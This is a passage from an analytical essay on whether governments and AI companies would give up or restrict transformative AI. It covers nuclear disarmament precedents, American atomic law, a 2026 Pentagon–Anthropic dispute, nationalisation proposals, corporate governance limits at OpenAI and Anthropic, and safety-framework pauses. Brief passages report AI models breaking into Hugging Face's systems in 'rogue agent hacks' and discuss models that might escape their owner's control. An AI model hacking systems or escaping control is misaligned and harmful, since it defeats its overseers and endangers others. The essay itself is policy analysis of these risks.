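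States that already have a powerful weapon seem to value it more. Egeland defines a "hard case" of nuclear disarmament as one in which a state destroys its whole arsenal even though it has an active weapons industry that many people have a stake in keeping, and a public culture that treats the bomb as essential. No past case fully fits this description. Britain and France have kept their weapons, although it is hard to argue that they face greater threats than the dozens of smaller countries that could have built a bomb and did not.

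The closest match Egeland finds is Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807. The trade was profitable and powerful interests defended it, yet Britain gave it up during its wars with Napoleon. This shows that a state can give up a great deal of money even when it has a dangerous rival. But campaigners won mainly by persuading people that the trade was wrong, and danger to Britain was not the reason it ended. If the precedent applies to AI, it suggests that moral opposition might persuade a government to give up the technology when fear of it would not.

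The United States once offered to give up atomic weapons, which many people considered decisive. Its Baruch Plan proposed international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed.

### How AI compares with the technologies that states gave up

Maas suggests that states found it easier to give up a technology unilaterally when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the technology, and when the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that AI mostly lacked these features.

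AI research was once easier to give up. DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent ten years on a Strategic Computing Initiative to develop "machines that think". It dropped the project in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical uses of computers, such as simulating nuclear explosions. One funder could end the project, and few people would have lost income from it. In 2026 developers sell each new model while they train the next, and investors are eager for a share of the proceeds. A government that stopped AI development now would end a profitable business as well as give up a future capability.

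South Africa's decision was much simpler because one institution controlled the programme. The head of government was directly in charge, few ministers knew that the programme existed, and the president could end it with written instructions. Officials in the military and the atomic energy corporation resisted, but they could not take the programme elsewhere. Formal control may not be enough, however, since neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin could make the Soviet military stop. No institution has even formal control over AI, because rival companies in two countries are developing it and some of them have published their models' weights.

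Control over chips is more concentrated. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that some researchers compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium in a bomb, because the chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does less good once somebody has released a trained model.

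AI fits Maas's description better when it comes to public aversion. Mass protests helped keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Switzerland's programme ended after a fierce public debate. Many people are anxious about AI too, and some have gone to court to stop it. But many of the people who worry about AI also rely on it in their daily lives, which was not true of nuclear weapons. Egeland concludes that disarmament probably requires a stigma against the weapon. A similar stigma would be harder to create for a product that people find useful, though a serious accident could change their minds.

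### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and set out the main objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, but AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI. AI is also changing faster, and people disagree about its risks in a way they did not about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

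Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when two technologies are very different. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, examples of failed policies, and a reminder that governments once seriously discussed radical proposals. This is a good defence of using the analogy as a source of policy ideas, but the analogy is less helpful for predicting whether governments and companies will decline to own transformative AI, because a prediction depends on the cases being alike. Most of the differences that critics list also make restraint less likely for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

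Maas accepts that states have a mixed record, but replies that they have shown more restraint than their rational interests would predict, and often more than people expected at the time. The spread of nuclear weapons is an example. According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 new states might acquire the bomb within a decade. The US Defense Department predicted eight, for a total of twelve. Counting South Africa, only six more states have built nuclear weapons in the sixty years since.

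Self-interest can explain some of this gap, because other countries changed what states stood to gain or lose by abstaining. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how, after India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States reaffirmed its promises to protect allies that went without the bomb, the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions, and exporters tightened their controls on nuclear equipment. West Germany gave up the idea of a bomb partly because the United States threatened to abandon the alliance. The Defense Department's list of reasons for abstaining included cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, foreign reactions and moral pressure, none of which requires a state to think that the weapon would endanger its owner.

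The remaining evidence, including Sweden's decision, is a reason to be slightly less pessimistic about AI than models of pure competition would suggest. It does not support confidence that states will decline to own it, especially since no one can offer the United States or China the kind of protection that the United States offered West Germany.

The nuclear record could also understate how cautious states would be with AI. Barring accidents, a warhead in storage harms nobody, and it cannot escape and act against the country that built it. South Africa could keep its bombs for a decade without fearing them. A government convinced that an AI system was likely to act against its owner would have a reason to give the system up that South Africa never had.

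## When the state takes a dangerous technology out of private hands

The governments that gave up nuclear and biological weapons already owned them. When companies own a dangerous technology, a government can also take it over. The shareholders then lose the technology because it is dangerous, but the state now owns it.

A government that fears a technology may take it over or give it up, depending on what it fears. It may worry that a company will sell its AI to an enemy, let thieves copy the weights, or become too powerful to regulate. Owning the AI would help with all three. If it worries that nobody can control the AI, taking ownership makes people safer only if the state is more careful than the company was. Officials may well believe they would be, just as many AI developers believe they are more careful than their rivals.

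### The American atomic monopoly

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the United States, the enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. The Commission also owned the plants that produced this material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a weapon. Private companies could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell it. The Act banned patents on atomic weapons and made information about them secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone outside the government.

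Congress took very little from private owners. The government had paid for the wartime bomb project and already owned its plants, and the Act promised compensation to anyone who owned fissionable material. Congress mainly argued over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. Companies went on doing much of the work as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the reactors at Hanford that made plutonium for bombs, but it owned neither the reactors nor the plutonium.

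The Act kept bomb material out of private hands, but it did not make the government cautious. The American stockpile grew from 9 weapons in 1946 to about 1,700 in 1954. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and the fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

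The monopoly also did not extend beyond American borders. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its first bomb in 1949. Britain had worked with the United States on the wartime project, but the 1946 Act cut it off from American atomic secrets. A few months later, Britain decided to build its own bomb, partly because of this exclusion and partly for other reasons, including prestige. It tested one in 1952.

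The government relaxed its monopoly when atomic energy began to look useful for more than weapons. Companies wanted to build power stations, and officials worried that the Soviet Union or Britain would build them first and sell them abroad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, while the government kept ownership of the fuel and leased it to them. Few companies came forward until 1957, when Congress limited their liability for accidents.

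In 1964 the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act let licensed companies own the fuel as well and set a timetable for ending the leases. By then the government had more enriched uranium than its weapons needed, and reactors were starting to compete with coal. Supporters of the change wanted nuclear power to become an ordinary business that paid for its own fuel.

Plutonium was as dangerous in 1964 as it had been in 1946, but private owners now had a profitable use for nuclear material, and the government now trusted its licences and inspections to keep them from misusing it. The government never gave up its own nuclear weapons or let companies own any.

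In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the American atomic laws as a precedent for restricting AI research. They note that there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group or other non-state body having a nuclear weapon, though they say secrecy may have contributed to this only indirectly. Government ownership is probably not the main reason either, because the record has been just as good in the six decades since companies were allowed to own nuclear fuel. Enriching uranium is difficult and expensive, whereas anyone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

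### What the American government could do about AI

If the American government wanted more control over AI, it could start by changing what it buys. It can refuse to use a model unless the developer accepts its terms, but a developer that doesn't need the government's business can reject them. The Constitution limits how far the government can punish a company for refusing, and the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic has tested those limits.

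The government could also require a licence to train or release the most powerful models. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow this, because the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. However, Congress would have to pass a law first, because American courts expect an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also worry that the procedures an agency must follow would be too slow for AI.

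Classifying AI research as secret would be harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher explain that the government would be stopping people from speaking before they had spoken, which courts presume is unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 it sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. AI researchers have already published much of what a new developer needs to know, so secrecy would mainly protect future discoveries.

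The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, and President Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025. The Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953, so using the Act now would not make the government a developer's owner. Current rules also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The government could therefore probably make a developer sell it a model already on the market, but the developer could argue that a version without its usual restrictions is a different product.

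A president who seized a company without a law authorizing it would probably lose in court. President Truman took over the steel mills without such a law in 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back.

Congress could authorise buying all or part of a company, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its share sale, half of Anthropic would cost $750 billion. Congress might instead tax AI companies and collect the tax in shares. Courts would have to accept that this was really a tax, and the Constitution also restricts federal taxes on property.

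The government does not always have to pay when it bans or destroys something dangerous. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that Virginia could make landowners cut down cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying them for the value of the cedars. Developers would certainly challenge a ban on their models and might win some compensation. Even so, American law probably makes it cheaper for a government to ban a dangerous AI system than to take it, so a government that chose to pay for one would presumably want to use it.

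### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government threatened Anthropic for refusing to let the military use Claude without restrictions. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

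That autumn the department asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. Both bans were only promises in a contract. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not monitor the department's use of it, change it or shut it down.

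On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners and with other agencies. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without restrictions. Congress had created the supply chain risk designation to guard against sabotage by adversaries. At the same meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable.

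Amodei refused, and the government carried out the first threat. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures that month and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the first of the two laws. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling leaves the department free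 to choose another supplier.

Judge Lin did not believe that the government saw Anthropic as a saboteur. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." By April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

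The second case went better for the government. In May, two of the three appeals judges in Washington suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work, but Judge Lin's ruling prevents the wider boycott.

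On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling threatened all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not yet ruled on the request on 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

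The department's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Anthropic could reply that it never claimed a right to approve operations and had offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Thayer's argument is a better reason to choose another supplier than to try to cut Anthropic off from every company that works with the military.

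Neither side wanted the military to give up AI. The department accepted that all such models are hard to understand and predict, and responded by replacing Claude with other companies' models. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It was also introducing advanced models tuned for military use. The dispute was about how the military could use a fairly controllable system, so it is weaker evidence of what a government would do with one that might escape control. Still, when a developer warned that its own product was unsafe for a particular use, the government demanded that use anyway.

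### Government stakes in the United States and China

The Trump administration has also considered becoming a part-owner of AI companies. Adam Thierer's essay *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) reports that over the previous year the government had taken stakes or special "golden shares" in a dozen companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel. The government used its powers over U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. By June 2026 senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

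Trump hinted that he liked the idea, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). Left-wing Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security) describes his proposal for a public fund that would take 50 percent of the stock of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

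A public stake gives the government a reason to want AI companies to succeed. If it owned half of a company and an expensive safety rule lowered the share price, it would bear half of the loss. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping the fund that holds the stake separate from the regulators, but the same elected officials would ultimately be responsible for both.

China directs its AI companies without owning most of them. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services likely to influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Chinese law also requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. A Chinese company would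 have little chance of winning even part of a lawsuit against its government, as Anthropic could against the American government.

The Chinese government seems to fear losing control of information and of powerful companies, so it supervises AI companies closely while helping them grow. It also lets them publish the weights of their best models, after which it can't stop foreigners from using them. It would be unlikely to allow this if it considered the models too dangerous for others to own.

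### The case for nationalisation

The strongest argument for nationalising the American AI companies comes from what the companies say about the danger. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, and finds it nihilistic to keep building a technology while believing it carries that risk. He also objects to a private company proposing how much danger the public should accept, citing a bill Anthropic drafted under which regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do about $1 billion of damage.

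Ackerman suspects that some of the warnings are advertising meant to attract investors. He thinks this strengthens the case for public control, since the public can't tell whether the companies are building something deadly or committing fraud. But if the warnings are mostly advertising, the government would be seizing an overvalued business, and ordinary fraud law might be a better remedy.

In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he says the owners should get nothing, because he sees the issue as whether the people or the companies are sovereign. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but that law no longer allows the government to requisition property, and the Constitution would require compensation. His plan would need a new law and probably a very different Supreme Court.

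Some AI company leaders have expected some form of government takeover. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project." His remark is unusually close to an owner's offer to hand over the technology. But Altman has not given OpenAI to the government, and he was discussing who should build AGI rather than whether anyone should.

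Other supporters of nationalisation give reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who expect their products to destroy many people's livelihoods can hardly call partial public ownership unfair. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Sanders (Nathan Sanders, not the senator) propose public ownership if investors lose interest, which has not happened to Anthropic, so that the models can serve democratic values instead of profit. All these writers want the public to gain from AI, so a government that followed their advice would have more reason to keep the technology.

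### The case against

Thierer argues in an essay for the R Street Institute that government ownership would make AI worse and the government more dangerous. Officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. He gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help reform it, concluded that the airlines had so much influence over the board that it had to be abolished. Thierer also credits the United States' lead over other countries to private investment and free experimentation, and he expects the country to lose that lead under public ownership.

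These are good reasons to expect a state-owned industry to develop AI more slowly, but they would not persuade someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. If the risk of extinction is close to Hubinger's estimate, slower progress might be the best result of nationalisation. Thierer doesn't discuss that possibility and recommends general taxes and regulations instead. He also assumes that a public monopoly would be slow, although the government's atomic monopoly built about 1,700 bombs in eight years.

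Thierer's warning about freedom is harder to dismiss. People increasingly use AI to find information and to write, and a government that owned the models could control the text they produce about it. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation and fears that a state monopoly could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself." In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company with its own lawyers. If the government had owned Claude, employees could have objected or resigned, but no supplier could have refused. Private ownership gave only partial protection, though, because the government turned to other companies.

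Some socialists oppose nationalisation too. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to make labour cheaper and to concentrate power, and that public ownership does not change this. A similar argument could be made about safety, since a model that might escape its developer's control could also escape the government's. A government that took over a laboratory would probably keep most of its engineers, and the takeover would not in itself improve their understanding of the model.

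### Rivals' reactions to a state monopoly

Nationalisation would reduce the number of organisations that could start a disaster. In the earlier example of nine independent rivals, the chance that at least one would deploy was 61 percent. Merging them into a single state project would make deployment less likely if the project's own chance of deploying was below 61 percent. The calculation leaves out other countries, which might change their behaviour in response to the merger.

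Other countries would probably find an American state project more threatening than several competing companies. They might assume it was a weapons programme, and secrecy would make it harder for the United States to convince them otherwise. China could respond by merging its own laboratories and chips, which would weaken the American advantage in compute. Allies might start their own programmes if the United States shut them out, as it did Britain in 1946. But a government that owned its country's whole AI industry could promise a rival that it would stop, and could keep that promise without first having to win a case against its own companies.

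### Whether governments refuse what they fear

The American and Chinese governments have mostly responded to dangerous technology by trying to control it. After Hiroshima, Congress kept atomic material from companies while the government made more bombs. In 2026 the Defense Department demanded fewer limits on an AI model that its developer considered unreliable for some military uses. China supervises its AI companies and wants them to succeed. In each case, fear affected who could own or control the technology, but neither government concluded that it should do without the technology.

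All of these governments thought they could control the technology and mainly feared what others might do with it. A government that came to fear the AI itself might behave differently. If it had nationalised the AI, it would not need to persuade shareholders to accept a shutdown or compensate them for one. But it would also have less to fear from lawsuits, which might make a private owner cautious, because people can generally sue the American government only where it has agreed to let them.

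A state that owned AI would also have officials whose careers and budgets depended on keeping it. South Africa's president could end a small, secret nuclear programme with written instructions, but Soviet leaders could not make their military give up biological weapons. A nationalised AI industry would be much larger than either programme, and the armed forces would probably be among its most important users.

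## How companies limit their own ownership and profit

A company can voluntarily give up parts of ownership. It can cap what its investors earn, let people with no financial stake choose its directors, or promise to stop training if its models become too dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted such limits. How strongly a limit suggests that a company would give up transformative AI depends on which powers the limit restricts and who can cancel it.

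### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It needed far more money for computing than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and later investors had lower caps. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, which also controlled the subsidiary.

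The caps would have cost investors money only if OpenAI became extremely valuable, as it might if it built transformative AI. OpenAI could also loosen them fairly easily. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI would let the caps rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would rise to more than 600 times after ten years.

OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI has since sold more shares, which diluted these stakes. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price has risen more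 than tenfold after 15 years.

The change leaves the non-profit with more money if OpenAI does moderately well and probably with less if it does extremely well. Suppose the old caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, investors could have claimed all of it under the caps, while a 26 percent stake gives the non-profit $130 billion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would have been entitled to $9 trillion under the caps, while a 26 percent stake gives it $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares are worth.

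Altman told employees in May 2025 that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it seemed that one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies. Investors were also pressing for a change. SoftBank had led a $40 billion funding round on terms that let it cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI gave up its limit on profit just as large profits were becoming more plausible, partly because investors would put in more money without it.

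### The non-profit's control of OpenAI

The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI had planned to end this control but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Its agreements with the attorneys general allow a safety committee of the Foundation to stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and require directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

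The attorneys general may be the most important safeguard in this arrangement because they are the only people in it from outside OpenAI. When the new structure began, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

The non-profit used its control against the company's leadership once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

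OpenAI's board had all the legal power it needed, including the power to let the company fail. But the staff could have rebuilt the technology at Microsoft, which already had a licence to use OpenAI's models. If the board had let the company fail, OpenAI would have lost its lead, probably to a larger company.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

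This is the closest any leading developer has come to promising that it would decline to own AGI. Somebody would still own it, but the leader would have one fewer competitor pushing it to neglect safety. In models of the race, an owner who trusted a rival to step aside would have much less reason to hurry.

OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions in its Charter hold. It would have to conclude that a rival was ahead, was close to AGI, and could be trusted with it. Companies that consider themselves the safest are unlikely to conclude that a rival can be trusted. The Charter also left the details to case-by-case agreements, and competition law might prevent two leading companies from combining.

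Something like this almost happened during the 2023 dispute. Ilya Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, later testified that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The directors were looking for a way out of a crisis, and there is no sign that they thought the Charter's conditions had been met.

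OpenAI's more recent statements fit poorly with the promise. OpenAI now argues that the future is safer if power is broadly distributed, and says it does not want a few companies or governments to hold that power. A company with that view would have a principled reason not to lend its staff and computers to whoever was ahead.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, the power to appoint a majority of its board, but it never capped its investors' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of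 people affected by its conduct.

Public benefit corporation status protects directors who choose safety over profit, but does little to force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue the company for balancing profit and public benefit badly. Someone harmed by its AI cannot sue on those grounds.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the Trust in the weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Trust could fill four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant since May, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats and did not have a working majority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust's other powers include a right to advance notice if Anthropic plans to transfer a sufficiently capable model, which would give its directors a chance to object.

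Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, which protects them from investors. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The agreement that governs the Trust was not public as of October 2026, so loops could only presume that it contained such a mechanism. Mowshowitz concluded from the share filing that the founders could overrule the Trust if employees supported them, and that the Trust would run the company only once enough founders had left. He also thought the Trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

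The Trust therefore restrains investors more than the founders. It could help prevent shareholders from dismissing leaders who had stopped a profitable project. It would be less effective if the trustees wanted to stop a project that the founders wanted to continue, and there is no public case of the Trust's directors blocking a model.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a company to share its profits if they pass a very high threshold. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the idea in 2020. They measured profits against the output of the whole world economy, and used brackets like those of an income tax. With world output of about $120 trillion, their illustrative brackets would be roughly these:

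| Annual profit as a share of world output | Annual profit in dollars | Share of profit in this bracket given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $160 billion on the last $800 billion. The total is $170.8 billion, or about 8.5 percent of its profit. A company with a profit of $20 trillion would owe about $6.2 trillion, or 31 percent.

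Today's AI companies are far below the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. At that rate, its operating profit would be about $7.4 billion a year, and would have to grow sixteenfold before the company owed anything.

The high threshold is meant to make the clause easy to sign, since a company gives up only money it does not expect to earn soon. A signature would therefore be weak evidence of how much the company feared its technology. No leading developer has publicly signed such a clause. OpenAI's profit caps came closest, but OpenAI abolished them before they cost any investor money.

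A windfall clause would be a contract, so the company could not cancel it on its own, as it can with a policy. But the company might move its profits to another business that had not signed, and a company earning a tenth of the world's output might be too powerful for a court to control. Even if the company paid in full, it would keep the model and make every decision about how to use it. The clause might make rivals less afraid of losing a race, but it would not stop anyone from pursuing the technology.

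### Promises to pause

Companies address danger more directly in safety frameworks, which are policies that list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company must have before it continues. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a framework in 2024.

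A company can rewrite its own safety framework. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. Under its new policy, it would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company made little sense while its competitors rushed ahead.

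These revisions are good evidence that promises made years in advance are unreliable. Anthropic made its promise when the dangerous models were hypothetical and withdrew it as they came closer to being built. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they can change it if they publish the change and their reasons.

OpenAI's framework faced a test in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

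OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, isolated risky work from the internet and expanded its monitoring, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. At the same time, it said it would revise the framework. Customers were soon using Astra, and Mowshowitz thought its quality was one reason Anthropic had struggled to compete that quarter.

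When OpenAI made its announcement, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

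The pauses show that companies will accept some delay and expense when their own systems alarm them. Because both followed break-ins, they are weaker evidence about what companies would do before an accident. In November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei described this as a precaution and not a response to a particular incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

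### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

A framework also needs people to apply it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

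OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for separate risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

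The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether these people still form a team. Specialists may assess each risk better if they work beside the engineers who build the models. However, they may find it harder to notice dangers that span several subjects, or to persuade the company to stop a launch, if no single group has that job. The reorganisation shows how easily management can rearrange the people who are supposed to restrain it, though it does not prove that OpenAI cares less about catastrophe.

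### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it judged the model too good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic also used the model itself. It said that its safety framework had not required the restriction, so its leaders made this decision without being bound by an earlier promise.

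Anthropic gave up the revenue from general sales while the restriction lasted, though the restriction may also have worked as advertising, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds unusually powerful.

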